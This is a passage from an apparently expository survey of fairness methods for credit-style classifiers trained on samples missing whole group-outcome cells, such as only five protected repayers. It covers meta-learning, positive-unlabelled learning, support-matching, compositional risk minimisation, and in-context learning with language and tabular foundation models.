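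The table shows accuracy and the gap in true positive rates on Shelke and colleagues' own recordings.

| Examples per label | MAML | FEAST | FairM2S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.4%, 0.129 | 55.9%, 0.090 | 61.5%, 0.060 |
| 3 | 53.8%, 0.167 | 57.9%, 0.157 | 60.3%, 0.429 |
| 5 | 55.3%, 0.204 | 55.8%, 0.152 | 60.3%, 0.012 |

Shelke and colleagues emphasise the fall in FairM2S's gap from 0.060 to 0.012, but with three examples per label the gap was 0.429 (standard deviation 0.337 across runs), the largest of any method they tested on these recordings. FairM2S did better on StressID, a public data set of 53 people. With one example per label, its accuracy there was 78.1% and its gap 0.062, compared with 66.2% and 0.192 for MAML. But 37 of those 53 people were stressed, so always guessing "stressed" would be right about 70% of the time.

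### Reweighting the source data with a small balanced set

Some fairness methods use meta-learning to choose weights for a large training set instead of adapting to a small one. Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness-Aware Meta-Learning via Nash Bargaining*, choose the weights that give the best results on a small validation set containing every group. They found that with earlier methods of this kind, fewer than 3% of the updates in most rounds of training pointed in a direction that helped every group. Their method first maximises the product of the groups' improvements, then switches to a chosen fairness goal. In their experiments, this improved performance by up to 10% and reduced disparities by up to 67%.

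A lender with complete source records would do harm by using this method with its five local files as the validation set. The method keeps a training example only if learning from it lowers the validation loss. In a linear model with no negative features, learning from a defaulter lowers the five repayers' scores and raises that loss. The method would therefore give every defaulter in the source data a weight of zero, leaving only repayers to train on.

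Shelke and colleagues also tested this bargaining method on their few-shot tasks. Its gaps were often small, but its accuracy was only 49% to 58%, which is close to guessing.

Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Component-Based Fairness in Face Attribute Classification with Bayesian Network-informed Meta Learning*, reduce the number of combinations of facial features that the validation data must cover. Ten yes-or-no features have 1,024 combinations, so the method uses a separate small set for each feature, with equal numbers of people who do and do not have it. A statistical model of how the features, labels and predictions are related then estimates the gaps in true positive rates. The method still requires positive examples both with and without each feature.

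Reweighting gradients may nevertheless work better than a direct penalty when groups are severely imbalanced. *Fairness-Aware Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Medical Glaucoma Diagnosis* (2025) finds this in a comparison of the two approaches for adapting a model to detect glaucoma. According to the paper, performance estimates for sparse groups also vary so much that they can undermine either kind of training.

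### Support-set requirements compared

None of the later few-shot papers describes an experiment that deliberately removed all examples of one combination of group and label. The table lists what each fairness term needs during adaptation and the most skewed samples in the published tests.

| Method | Cells required | If they are empty | Extra data required | Most severe skew tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
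| Fair-MAML | Any protected cell; protected positives for equal opportunity | Undefined; with protected positives alone, the penalty raises scores further | Related tasks | Five protected positives, on artificial data |
| Covariance constraint | At least one from each group | Zero penalty if one group is absent | Related tasks | One example per class, groups left to chance |
| PDFM | At least one from each group | Zero penalty, and its strength falls | Related tasks | Five examples per label, no controlled skew between groups |
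| FEAST | Depends on the fairness measure; both groups for the linking term | The auxiliary set can still supply a penalty | Related tasks and stored examples from them | Five examples per label, no controlled skew between groups |
| FairM2S | All four | Undefined, with no published rule | Related tasks with both sexes and both labels | One example per label, so at least two cells empty |

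## Methods that stand in for the missing examples

Some few-shot methods use examples of defaulters from other regions. The lender may also have defaulters in its own files without knowing who they are. If it keeps the files of all 500 protected applicants, 200 of those files belong to people who would default. Several methods use unlabelled files like these to make up for an empty cell, and another calculates the empty cell from the remaining cells, but each relies on an assumption in place of the missing examples.

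### Training on repayers and unlabelled applicants

Earlier, the lender estimated a model's false positive rate by subtracting the known repayers' share from the approval rate among all applicants. Positive-unlabelled learning, or PU learning, uses the same subtraction to train a model. Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, start from the risk, which is a model's average loss over the population. If q is the share of people who would repay, the risk is

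R = qR₊ + (1 − q)R₋,

where R₊ is the average loss on repayers and R₋ the average loss on defaulters. The lender has no labelled defaulters, so it cannot calculate R₋ directly. It can, however, treat every unlabelled applicant as a defaulter and calculate the average loss, U₋. A share q of these people are really repayers. The labelled repayers provide an estimate of the average loss from treating a repayer as a defaulter, P₋. Subtracting qP₋ from U₋ leaves the defaulters' part, so

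R = qR₊ + U₋ − qP₋.

The right-hand side needs only labelled repayers, unlabelled applicants and the base rate.

The new risk no longer pushes predictions towards approval without limit. In a logistic regression with the usual cross-entropy loss, its gradient with respect to the intercept is the average predicted probability among unlabelled applicants minus q, the repayment rate that the lender supplied. Training therefore stops raising the intercept once that average matches q.

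If the loss is the share of wrong decisions, the formula simplifies to q + s − 2qt, where s is the share of applicants a rule approves and t is its true positive rate. Suppose again that the source model approves exactly the applicants with strong credit histories, so s is 0.44 and t is 0.6 in the protected group. The table shows the estimated share of wrong decisions when the lender assumes different repayment rates q.

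| Rule for protected applicants | Assumed rate 30% | Correct rate, 60% | Assumed rate 72% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve strong histories | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Approve everyone | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Reject everyone | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

With the correct rate, the estimates equal the true error rates and the lender chooses the best of the three rules. Any assumed rate between about 37% and 70% leads to the same choice. Below that range the lender rejects everyone, and above it the lender approves everyone.

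The lender cannot find the right rate by choosing the one that gives the lowest estimated risk. *A Variational Approach for Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2019) points out that assuming a rate of 100% and labelling everyone positive brings the estimated risk to zero. To search this way, the lender would need some labelled negatives to check against.

Unlabelled files can also reveal a change that borrowed defaulters would hide. In the earlier example of a factory closure, 80% of protected defaulters had strong credit histories instead of 20%. The share of all protected applicants with strong histories would then be 68% instead of 44%. With the correct base rate, the estimated error from approving only applicants with strong histories rises to 0.56. A lender using PU learning would therefore approve everyone, which is the better of the two rules in that region.

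So far we have assumed that the lender knows t exactly. If it had to estimate t from the files of five repayers, it would choose the right rule only if at least three of them had strong histories, which happens about 68% of the time. If two did, it would approve everyone. If one or none did, which has a 9% chance, the formula would favour approving only applicants with weak histories. Fifty files would raise the chance of choosing correctly to about 84%.

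Small samples can also produce negative risk estimates, although a true risk cannot be negative. If all five repayers had strong histories, the estimated risk of approving only applicants with strong histories would be −0.16. A flexible neural network can push the estimate further below zero by memorising the labelled examples. Kiryo and colleagues therefore replace U₋ − qP₋ with zero whenever it is negative, because it estimates the defaulters' contribution to the risk, which cannot be less than zero.

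A test of the corrected method used handwritten digits, with even digits as positives, 100 labelled positives and 59,900 unlabelled images. The uncorrected method's training risk became negative and its performance on new images got worse. The corrected method ended with a lower test risk than a network trained on the same 100 positives plus 50 real negatives. *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026) builds on this correction for data in which one class is rare.

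### When the repayers are not a random draw

Positive-unlabelled (PU) learning requires the labelled repayers to be a random sample of all repayers. They are not a random sample if they come only from people the lender approved.

Suppose 90% of the 500 protected applicants would repay, and 60% of repayers and 20% of defaulters have strong histories. Approving everyone would be wrong about 50 people, while approving only those with strong histories would be wrong about 190. But if the labelled repayers all come from the source model's approvals, they all have strong histories, and PU learning would assume that every other repayer does too. With Kiryo and colleagues' correction, it would estimate that approving only applicants with strong histories has zero error, and so reject 180 people who would repay.

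The lender might notice that the 56% of applicants with strong histories cannot include all the repayers if the repayment rate is 90%. But a lender that had estimated the rate from the same files would probably settle on 56% and see nothing wrong.

### A fair version of positive-unlabelled learning

PU learning minimises errors but does nothing to equalise them between groups. *Fairness-aware Model-agnostic Positive and Unlabeled Learning* (Wu and He, 2022) adds a fairness adjustment in a four-step method called FairPUL.

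1. Train a model to predict whether a person has a label, treating unlabelled people as negatives. Call its prediction f.
2. Average f over labelled people held back from training. This estimates c, the share of true positives who have labels. Dividing f by c gives each person's probability of being positive.
3. Use these probabilities to estimate true and false positive rates. Someone with a probability of 0.7 counts as 0.7 of a positive and 0.3 of a negative.
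4. Search for group-specific decision rules that make the estimated gaps as small as possible.

Wu and He prove that the result approaches the most accurate fair classifier as the data grow, provided that the estimated probabilities approach the true ones. The second step makes this condition hard to meet when people with identical files can have different outcomes. In the lending example, applicants with strong histories repay 82% of the time and those with weak histories 43%. These rates average 66% over repayers, so the second step would estimate c at about two thirds of its real value. All the estimated probabilities would then be about 1.5 times their true values. Applicants with weak histories would appear to have a 65% chance of repaying, so they would pass a threshold of one half.

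In the main experiments on real data, Wu and He kept the labels of a random 90% of the positive training examples and removed all other labels. The table shows the F1 score, which is high when a model finds most of the positives with few false alarms, followed by the gap in true positive rates. German Credit concerns credit risk, and the third data set concerns heroin use.

| Method | COMPAS: F1, gap | German Credit: F1, gap | Drug use: F1, gap |
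|---|---|---|---|
| All labels available, no fairness adjustment | 0.604, 0.219 | 0.565, 0.061 | 0.777, 0.041 |
| Unlabelled people treated as negatives | 0.529, 0.237 | 0.471, 0.099 | 0.753, 0.086 |
| PU learning, no fairness adjustment | 0.644, 0.016 | 0.574, 0.054 | 0.871, 0.066 |
| FairPUL, equal opportunity | 0.648, 0.003 | 0.580, 0.034 | 0.897, 0.022 |

FairPUL had the best scores and the smallest gaps, but on COMPAS ordinary PU learning had already removed most of the gap. When Wu and He reduced the share of labelled positives on COMPAS to 50%, a linear model that treated unlabelled people as negatives rejected everyone, so its gap and F1 score were both zero. FairPUL still had an F1 score of 0.644 and a gap of 0.006.

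These tests chose the labelled positives at random, so the central assumption held by design. The lender's files also cover a far smaller share of positives than the tests did, 5 out of 300.

FairPUL also assumes that c is the same in both groups. Its estimates of true positive rates still hold if c differs, because c cancels out within each group, but its estimated false positive rates and final decisions depend on c being equal. In the extreme case, where the sample contains only positive examples from one group and no labelled repayers from the other, f would be close to zero for everyone in the other group, and the method would estimate that almost none of them would repay.

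### Matching labelled and unlabelled data

A missing-cell sample has labels for both outcomes, so a different approach is possible. Adversarial support-matching, which Kehrenberg and colleagues introduced in the same 2022 paper that describes "subgroup bias", combines labelled data that lack a cell with unlabelled data that contain every cell. The unlabelled data don't need to include outcomes or group membership.

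If the labelled data lack protected defaulters, Kehrenberg and colleagues first sort the unlabelled people into four clusters, intended to correspond to the four cells, then sample equally from each to make small sets called bags. A balanced bag of four people contains one from each cell. The matching labelled bag contains a protected repayer, another repayer and two defaulters from the other group, one standing in for the missing protected defaulter.

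An encoder converts each person's features into two parts, one meant to hold information about the outcome and the other about the group. A decoder reconstructs the original features from both parts, which discourages the encoder from discarding information. A discriminator receives the outcome parts for a whole bag and predicts whether the bag came from the labelled or the unlabelled data. The encoder learns to make the discriminator predict wrongly, while a classifier learns to predict the labels from the same outcome parts.

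If the outcome part still reveals group membership, the discriminator can recognise unlabelled bags by their protected defaulters. The encoder can prevent this by representing protected defaulters the same way as other defaulters. The balance of the bags rules out representing them as repayers, because the unlabelled bag would then appear to contain three repayers and one defaulter, while the labelled bag contains two of each.

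According to Proposition 1 in the paper, a perfect match makes the representation useless for predicting group membership among people with any outcome that lacks a group in the labelled data. In the proof, protected defaulters and other defaulters in the unlabelled data both have the same distribution of representations as the labelled defaulters, so they have the same distribution as each other. Any classifier built on the representation then has equal false positive rates for the two groups. The proposition does not cover repayers, because the labelled data already include repayers from both groups.

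The proof also assumes that the distribution of people within each cell is the same in both data sets and the wider population. Only the sizes of the cells may differ.

The first test used green and purple images of the digits 2 and 4, with no purple 4s in the labelled data. Four comparison methods did no better than chance on purple images. Support-matching with clustered bags kept accuracy on the worse-performing colour at around 95% or higher across 30 runs. The version that sampled unlabelled images without balancing them usually did well too, but in one run it did no better than the comparison methods.

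Recognising smiles in photographs of celebrities, with gender as the group, was harder. Kehrenberg and colleagues removed each of the four combinations of gender and smiling in turn. When they balanced the bags using the true labels, the method came close to one trained on all the labels. Clustering often gave worse results than random sampling, because it identified only about 60% of the missing combination correctly. Random sampling worked reasonably well because the four combinations did not differ greatly in size. The lender could not count on such similar sizes in a region where few protected applicants defaulted.

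A third test, closer to lending, used census incomes, with high-earning women missing from the labelled data. Clustering helped, but its accuracy was only 70% and results varied widely between runs.

The problem becomes less well defined when a whole group is missing. With no purple digits in the labelled data, the method could match the bags equally well by sorting the images into 2s and 4s, or by grouping green 2s with purple 4s and green 4s with purple 2s. Only the tendency of neural networks to find simpler solutions favours the correct grouping. The median result over 30 runs was still high, but some runs failed badly.

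A lender with only positive labels cannot use the method on those labels alone, because the labelled bags must include both outcomes. An earlier method, applied to similar problems in *Null-sampling for Interpretable and Fair Representations* (Kehrenberg, Bartlett and colleagues, 2020), also needs labelled outcomes to train the final classifier. It learns to remove group information using a representative set that records group membership but no outcomes. This assumes that group and outcome are almost unrelated in that set. Otherwise, removing all group information also removes information about the outcome, which is the difficulty Parikh and colleagues found with marginal invariance.

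### Calculating one cell from the other three

The lender might do without unlabelled data if the labelled cells contained enough information to work out the missing one. Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Risk Minimization*, assume that each attribute has a separate effect on the features, which they express as an "energy". For an outcome y and a group a, the distribution of features is

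P(x | y, a) ∝ exp(−E₁(x, y) − E₂(x, a)).

The first energy depends on the outcome and the second on the group, and neither depends on the combination. It follows that

P(x | protected defaulter) ∝ P(x | other defaulter) × P(x | protected repayer) / P(x | other repayer).

In the lending example, 60% of protected repayers, 80% of unprotected repayers and 30% of unprotected defaulters have strong histories. The formula gives strong histories a weight of 0.3 × 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.225 and weak histories a weight of 0.7 × 0.4 / 0.2 = 1.4. Scaling these weights to add up to 1 gives a prediction that 14% of protected defaulters have strong histories. The true figure is 20%, so the additive assumption is slightly wrong here. After the factory closure, the true figure would be 80%, but the prediction would still be 14% because the three known cells would not have changed.

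The practical method, CRM, trains a classifier to predict group and outcome together instead of modelling these distributions directly. The classifier scores each cell by adding a score for each attribute and an adjustment for that cell. CRM then calculates the missing cell's adjustment from the training examples and replaces the cells' shares in the training data with their expected shares in use. If the expected shares are unknown, CRM assumes all cells are equally common.

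Mahajan and colleagues removed one cell at a time from the training and validation data of several benchmarks and left the test data complete. The table shows accuracy in the worst cell, averaged over the choice of removed cell. Group DRO trains the model to do better on the worst-performing cell among those present, and logit correction adjusts scores to account for the cells' unequal sizes.

| Data | Ordinary training | Group DRO | Logit correction | CRM | CRM, no cell removed |
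|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (birds on land or water backgrounds) | 43.0% | 42.3% | 75.5% | 78.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA (celebrity faces) | 39.0% | 67.8% | 57.4% | 81.8% | 89.0% |
| MultiNLI (text) | 7.5% | 34.3% | 54.3% | 58.7% | 74.7% |
| CivilComments (text) | 55.9% | 61.6% | 65.7% | 67.9% | 70.0% |

CRM lost less accuracy than the other methods, particularly on CelebA. The calculated adjustment was essential, since CRM's CelebA result fell to 58.9% with the adjustment learned in training. These results are averages, and some individual cases were poor. When one particular cell was removed from MultiNLI, CRM's worst-cell accuracy was 31%. The benchmarks all consist of images or text, so they offer little evidence about whether the additive assumption suits financial records.

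With two groups and two outcomes, CRM needs three cells to recover the fourth. Mahajan and colleagues prove that cells outside the "discrete affine hull" of the observed cells cannot be recovered from the additive assumption alone. A single cell's hull contains only that cell. With more attributes, CRM needs a smaller share of the possible combinations, because the number of randomly chosen cells needed grows almost in proportion to the number of attributes, while the number of combinations grows exponentially.

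If the lender has complete records from its old region, it can apply this to a positive-only sample by treating region as a third attribute, alongside group and repayment. The four old cells and the one new cell are then enough to recover the other three new cells. For protected defaulters, the lender multiplies their old distribution by the change observed among protected repayers. This assumes that moving to the new region changes repayers and defaulters in the same way, and five files give only a rough estimate of that change.

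### Carrying labels over from the old region

Other methods combine complete records from the old region with unlabelled applicants from the new one. *Transferring Fairness under Distribution Shifts via Fair Consistency Regularization* (An, Ding and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that requires the new applicants' groups but not their outcomes. A recent copy of the model in training, called the teacher, assigns provisional labels to the new examples. The model then learns to give the same labels to slightly altered inputs, such as cropped photographs.

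Ordinary training of this kind can favour groups for which the teacher model already makes confident predictions. The fair version gives more weight to combinations of group and provisional label that have few confident predictions. It also uses LAFTR to keep the model fair on the old data.

An and colleagues tested a fair version of consistency training by transferring a model from one collection of face images to another. The model predicted gender, and race was the protected attribute. LAFTR alone had an accuracy of 74.4% on the new faces and an equalized-odds gap of 9.8 percentage points, averaged over the two outcomes. Adding ordinary consistency training raised accuracy to 83.9% but left the gap at 9.3 points. The fair version raised accuracy to 85.5% and reduced the gap to 5.7 points. On census data, it also made a model trained on California fairer in most other states, with slightly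 better accuracy.

The theory assumes that small alterations can connect old and new members of the same cell, and that different cells do not overlap. Photographs may come close to meeting these assumptions, but applicants with nearly identical files can have different outcomes. The theory also requires the teacher to be wrong about fewer than a third of the people in every cell. The lender's source model rejects 40% of protected repayers, so it would not meet this requirement.

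In *Fair Transfer Learning with Missing Protected Attributes*, Coston, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2019) reweight the old records to resemble the new population. If a type of applicant is twice as common in the new region as in the old one, each old record of that type counts double. This corrects for the change as long as people with the same recorded features are equally likely to repay in both regions.

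Two proposed fairness adjustments apply when group membership is known in only one region. If it is known in the old region, the first adjusts the weights to bring the groups' repayment rates closer together. If it is known in the new region, the second adjusts them to reduce the difference in the groups' average scores there.

One experiment used data modelled on mobile-phone loans in two East African countries, with four groups defined by age and gender. Without adaptation, the largest difference in approval rates between groups in the new country was 8.1 percentage points. Reweighting alone reduced it to 7.2, and the two fairness adjustments reduced it to 3.3 and 4.4, with little effect on how well the model ranked borrowers. The trade-off was worse for predicting health costs, where the second adjustment reduced the largest difference from 30.2 points to 3.4 but lowered the AUC from 0.80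 to 0.71.

These results measure demographic parity, so they do not show whether error rates became more equal. The method also does not use the five local outcomes. After a factory closure, it would detect the increase in applicants with strong histories but would still use a repayment rate of 82% for them, when the true rate was 53%.

### What a few real defaulters would add

Niu, du Plessis and colleagues (2016), in *Theoretical Comparisons of Positive-Unlabeled Learning against Positive-Negative Learning*, compare PU learning with training on labelled examples of both outcomes. They derive upper bounds on how much worse each trained model can be than the best available one. With n₊ labelled positives, n₋ labelled negatives and n_u unlabelled cases, PU learning has the tighter bound if

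q/√n₊ + 1/√n_u < (1 − q)/√n₋.

With five labelled repayers, 500 unlabelled applicants and a repayment rate of 60%, the left-hand side is 0.31. The right-hand side is 0.40 with one labelled defaulter and 0.28 with two, so two labelled defaulters would give ordinary training the tighter bound. Ordinary training would need only three even with unlimited unlabelled applicants. With 50 labelled repayers and 500 unlabelled applicants, it would need ten.

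PU learning compares much better when positives are rare. If only 10% of people were positive, as with some diseases, five positives and 500 unlabelled cases would give a tighter bound than the same five positives and up to 101 labelled negatives. The digit experiment by Kiryo and colleagues also satisfies the inequality, and PU learning did better there than training with 50 labelled negatives.

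With samples as small as the lender's, both bounds are too loose to guarantee a useful model. They also assume that the base rate is known and that each labelled sample is a random draw from its class. The inequality also leaves out a benefit of having data on real defaulters, which is that the lender can use it to test the assumptions behind the other methods. For example, if the lender wanted to know whether 20% or 80% of protected defaulters had strong histories, it could check five chosen at random, go with the majority, and be right about 94% of the time.

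The lender would have to approve some applicants at random to find those defaulters without selection bias. About a dozen randomly approved loans to protected applicants would produce, on average, five defaulters and seven or eight repayers. The drawback is that the lender knowingly makes some loans it would otherwise refuse, and some borrowers take on debts they cannot repay.

Rateike and colleagues make this kind of exploration a permanent part of the decision rule. Every applicant has some chance of approval, and the model learns from refused applicants' files as well as from observed outcomes. In their experiments, learning was more stable than with an earlier method that used only labelled cases, and the decisions were fairer and more profitable. But they assume that the quality the decision-maker cares about is equally common in both groups. To check whether repayment rates are equal,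 a lender would have to make random loans to the other group as well.

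## Skewed examples given to language models and tabular foundation models

A lender with five local files could skip training and put the files in a prompt with a new applicant's record, then have a large language model predict whether the applicant will repay. Repeated fine-tuning on only positive examples would make a model accept everyone, but putting such examples in a prompt has not done so in experiments so far. The prompted examples have sometimes narrowed the gaps between groups and sometimes widened them.

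### Learning from examples without changing the weights

This is called in-context learning. For a language model, software first turns each record into a line of text listing the person's age, education, income and so on. The prompt usually contains the task description and permitted answers, then the labelled examples, then the new record without its outcome. A tabular foundation model takes the table directly as input. Its developers pre-train it on a huge number of tables, often artificial ones, to predict the missing labels of some rows from the rows that have labels. In use, the lender's examples serve as the labelled rows.

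Each fine-tuning step on a repayer's file raises the score a little, and these increases add up. In-context learning has no training steps, so the effect of five repayers depends on how pre-training taught the model to use such examples. Suppose a tabular model had been pre-trained on tables in which every repayment rate from 0 to 100% was equally common and the features were uninformative. Its best prediction would follow the same Bayesian calculation as Ji and colleagues' estimate of the true positive rate, giving 0.86 after five repayers out of five and 0.94 after sixteen out of sixteen. It would still approve everyone at a threshold of one half, but its prediction from the five files would stay at 0.86 however many times it processed them.

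A language model has more information to use. The prompt indicates that default is possible, and the model's training text includes a great deal about who defaults on loans. That information can partly make up for the three empty cells, but it can also introduce stereotypes about the groups.

### Examples in which sex predicts income

An early experiment, in 2023, used a different kind of skew. Researchers gave 32 examples from the Adult income records to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They varied how much the share of high earners differed between the men and women in these examples, and kept the test data balanced. The equalized-odds gap here is the larger of the gaps between men and women in true and false positive rates.

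| Difference in the examples | GPT-3.5: accuracy, parity gap, equalized-odds gap | GPT-4: accuracy, parity gap, equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.5%, 0.033, 0.057 | 72.0%, 0.10, 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 69.5%, 0.026, 0.062 | 78.5%, 0.11, 0.14 |
| 1 | 70.5%, 0.12, 0.20 | 79.0%, 0.28, 0.34 |

With no examples, the parity gaps were 0.17 for GPT-3.5 and 0.21 for GPT-4. Balanced examples therefore made both models fairer, while the most skewed examples made GPT-4 less fair than it was with none. Accuracy was highest with the most skewed examples, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have chosen those examples.

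A difference of 1 means that every man in the examples has a high income and every woman a low one, so sex predicts income perfectly. A positive-only sample contains no such link. The 2023 results show that a language model will pick up a false link between group and outcome from its prompt, but they do not show what it does when its examples are five repayers from one group.

### Positive-only examples in a prompt

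Hu, Liu and Du (2024), in *Strategic Demonstration Selection for Improved Fairness in LLM In-Context Learning*, tested a case closer to the lender's. They gave GPT-3.5 eight examples from the Adult dataset and compared three ways of choosing them. The last two columns are calculated from the gaps and ratios they published.

| Examples | Accuracy | Equalized-odds gap | Women labelled high earners | Men labelled high earners |
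|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 0.32 | 15% | 38% |
| Both sexes, both income levels | 73.1% | 0.19 | 31% | 48% |
| Women only, both income levels | 73.3% | 0.19 | 33% | 49% |
| Women only, one income level | 72.3% | 0.19 | 32% | 48% |

According to the paper's appendix, the women in the last row were all high earners, though another part of the paper uses the same code for low earners. Either way, examples with a single label worked about as well as the balanced set and did not lead the model to give everyone that label.

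Hu and colleagues conclude that prompts should favour the minority group, but on the income data the advantage over a balanced prompt was slight and varied with the choice of examples. The ratio of women's to men's high-income predictions averaged 0.68 when the examples were all women, from both income levels, and 0.65 when the set was balanced, but individual draws of the women-only set ranged from 0.63 to 0.73. On records of credit-card customers, the results depended on the model. A prompt with eight examples, all women who had missed a payment according to the appendix, cut GPT-4 Turbo's parity gap from 0.297 to 0.020. The same kind of prompt raised GPT-3.5's equalized-odds gap from 0.094 to 0.133.

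A more recent experiment matches the lender's sample except in size. In one setting of *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, sixteen examples, all from the protected group and all with the favourable outcome. They used three data sets. Each entry below gives the demographic parity gap, then the gap in true positive rates.

| Data and protected attribute | No examples | Balanced examples | Positive-only examples |
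|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 0.262, 0.179 | 0.156, 0.096 | 0.128, 0.057 |
| Adult, race | 0.213, 0.161 | 0.151, 0.091 | 0.076, 0.045 |
| COMPAS, sex | 0.236, 0.149 | 0.015, 0.026 | 0.183, 0.158 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.608, 0.778 | 0.551, 0.675 | 0.553, 0.684 |
| Credit cards, sex | 0.087, 0.194 | 0.025, 0.033 | 0.080, 0.096 |
| Credit cards, age | 0.018, 0.023 | 0.067, 0.070 | 0.104, 0.091 |

Positive-only examples did better than balanced ones on Adult and worse, or no better, everywhere else. In the last row, the model treated the age groups almost equally before it was given any examples. The examples created a gap between them and cut accuracy from 77.9% to 67.6%. On Adult, where the model initially labelled far fewer women and members of racial minorities as high earners, accuracy rose by three to five points.

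The model did not approve everyone in any of these tests. Its recall averaged over the two outcomes ranged from 0.58 to 0.73, whereas approving everyone would have given exactly 0.5. In some tests it became stricter. Given that about a quarter of the people in Adult are high earners, the published accuracy and recall imply that GPT-4o-mini labelled about 36% of people as high earners with no examples, 30% with random examples and 25% with sixteen high-earning women. On the credit-card data, the share it expected to pay on time fell from about 93% to about 63% in the age test. Random examples caused almost the same fall, so it was not due to the sample being one-sided. On COMPAS, the share of favourable predictions seems to have risen.

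So it is hard to predict whether skewed examples will raise or lower a model's predictions, whereas in fine-tuning the gradient from a positive label always raises that example's score. GPT-3.5 labelled more people as high earners when given eight examples of women, and GPT-4o-mini labelled fewer when given sixteen. This may be because a model can treat the examples as a standard to meet. If the lender's five repayers all had excellent credit histories, a language model might start to reject applicants with merely good ones.

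Li and colleagues repeated the Adult tests on four stronger models, all since superseded. The results for race below list accuracy first, then the same two gaps.

| Model | No examples | Positive-only examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83.4%, 0.163, 0.219 | 79.6%, 0.134, 0.060 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.7%, 0.193, 0.098 | 83.0%, 0.139, 0.075 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 74.6%, 0.305, 0.336 | 78.4%, 0.120, 0.028 |
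| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 82.4%, 0.149, 0.165 | 72.5%, 0.185, 0.054 |

The gap in true positive rates narrowed for every model and was smaller than with balanced examples. But Qwen lost ten points of accuracy, and its parity gap grew. Adult is the data set on which positive-only examples had done best with GPT-4o-mini, so these results may not carry over to lending.

### Editing the examples

To find out which details of a prompt affect a model's decisions, Hu and colleagues changed one detail at a time in a set of eight examples. When they relabelled the men in an all-male set as women and changed nothing else, the ratio of women's to men's high-income predictions rose from 0.51 to 0.59. Relabelling women as men in an all-female set lowered it from 0.71 to 0.59. The stated sex of the people in the examples therefore affected the predictions independently of their jobs or education.

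When Hu and colleagues changed the labels in the all-female set so that every woman had the same income, the results got worse, with the ratio falling to 0.65 in one direction and 0.51 in the other. They suggest that false labels make the examples less reliable and teach the model noise.

Some researchers nevertheless propose flipping labels. They would relabel a defaulter from the protected group as having repaid, so that the prompt no longer ties the favourable outcome to the other group. The objection is that this falsifies the record, because the defaulter's income and debts stay in the prompt as those of someone who repaid. If a lender flipped every such label, the prompt would contain no defaulters from the protected group, as in a missing-cell sample, and some of its labels would also be false.

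Li and colleagues' results support the objection. Compared with random examples, flipped labels widened GPT-4o-mini's parity gap in four of the six tests. In the COMPAS test for race, they narrowed the gap from 0.393 to 0.235, but accuracy fell from 63.0% to 43.8%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. GPT-5's accuracy fell further in the Adult test for race, from 82.7% with random examples to 53.6% with flipped labels.

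A developer can also search for good examples without altering them. Hu and colleagues' FCG method sorts the training data into the four cells, groups similar people within each cell and picks a few representatives from each group. It then tests sets of these representatives on a small validation sample and favours people from the sets that gave accurate and fair predictions. With eight women of both income levels as examples, choosing them this way raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 73.3% to 77.9% and the ratio from 0.68 to 0.89. The lender could not use this method, because it needs candidates to choose from and labelled validation cases from both groups.

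### How the test data affect the measured gaps

Hu and colleagues tested their prompts on 512 people, with equal numbers from each combination of sex and income. Li and colleagues suspected that such balanced tests make language models look fairer than they are, so they ran the same prompts on a balanced sample of 512 people from the Adult dataset and on a random one. The average parity gap was 138% larger on the random sample, and the gap in true positive rates was 50% larger.

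Much of the first increase is to be expected, because the groups have equal base rates in the balanced sample but not in the random one, where even perfect predictions would have a parity gap.

A change in base rates alone should not affect true positive rates, so the second increase needs another explanation. Part of it may be noise. Only about 19 of 512 people drawn at random from Adult would be high-earning women, compared with 128 in the balanced sample, and chance differences increase the absolute gap when a group is that small. The average gap in true positive rates was almost the same in both samples for sex, at 0.093 and 0.089, but nearly doubled for race, from 0.090 to 0.172. The random sample probably contained even fewer high earners from racial minorities.

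### Choosing rows for tabular foundation models

Tabular foundation models can take thousands of examples as input at once, so a developer with plenty of data can leave some out and still have enough. In *Towards Fair In-Context Learning with Tabular Foundation Models*, Kenfack, Ebrahimi Kahou and Aïvodji (2025) tested three ways of preparing the examples for TabPFNv2, TabICL and TabDPT on eight data sets.

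Giving the model equal numbers of examples from each group made little difference. The researchers infer that under-representation was not the main source of the gaps, which may reflect historical bias or measurement errors. Removing the correlation between each feature and the protected attribute often made predictions less fair. On one income task, it raised TabPFNv2's parity gap from 0.14 to 0.26. The adjustment to each feature depended on the person's group, so the models learned to predict the group from the adjusted values, with up to 100% accuracy. Adjusting only the labelled examples, not the new cases, avoided this leak and made the predictions fairer.

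Kenfack and colleagues' most successful method kept only examples of people whose protected group was hard to predict from their other features. They trained a separate classifier to predict the group, then used conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible answers designed to contain the right one at least 95% of the time. They kept a person as an example if the set contained both groups. On the Adult dataset, this reduced TabPFNv2's parity gap from 17.0 to 5.5 percentage points and its gap in true positive rates from 8.8 to 3.9, while accuracy fell from 85.7% to 82.1%.

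The paper compares these figures with those for Hu and colleagues' method, which had 77.9% accuracy and a parity gap of 6.6 points. The comparison is uneven because the language model's figures come from the balanced test set.

A lender with files from both groups could train the group classifier without knowing any outcomes. But in a missing-cell sample, every protected person who passed the filter would still be a repayer, and with five files, almost nobody would be left to choose from. The smallest example set in the paper's sample-size tests had 100 people.

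### FairTFM: pre-training for fair predictions

Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues (2026), in *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, moved the correction into pre-training. Their model, FairTFM, is trained on 300,000 artificial tables. For each table, the training procedure picks a random feature to serve as the protected attribute, splits it into categories if it is continuous, and removes it from the ordinary features. The model receives this attribute for the labelled rows but never for the rows it has to predict.

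The network has one output for the label and another for the protected attribute, and training minimises

L = CE(ŷ, y) + λ·CE(ŝ, s),

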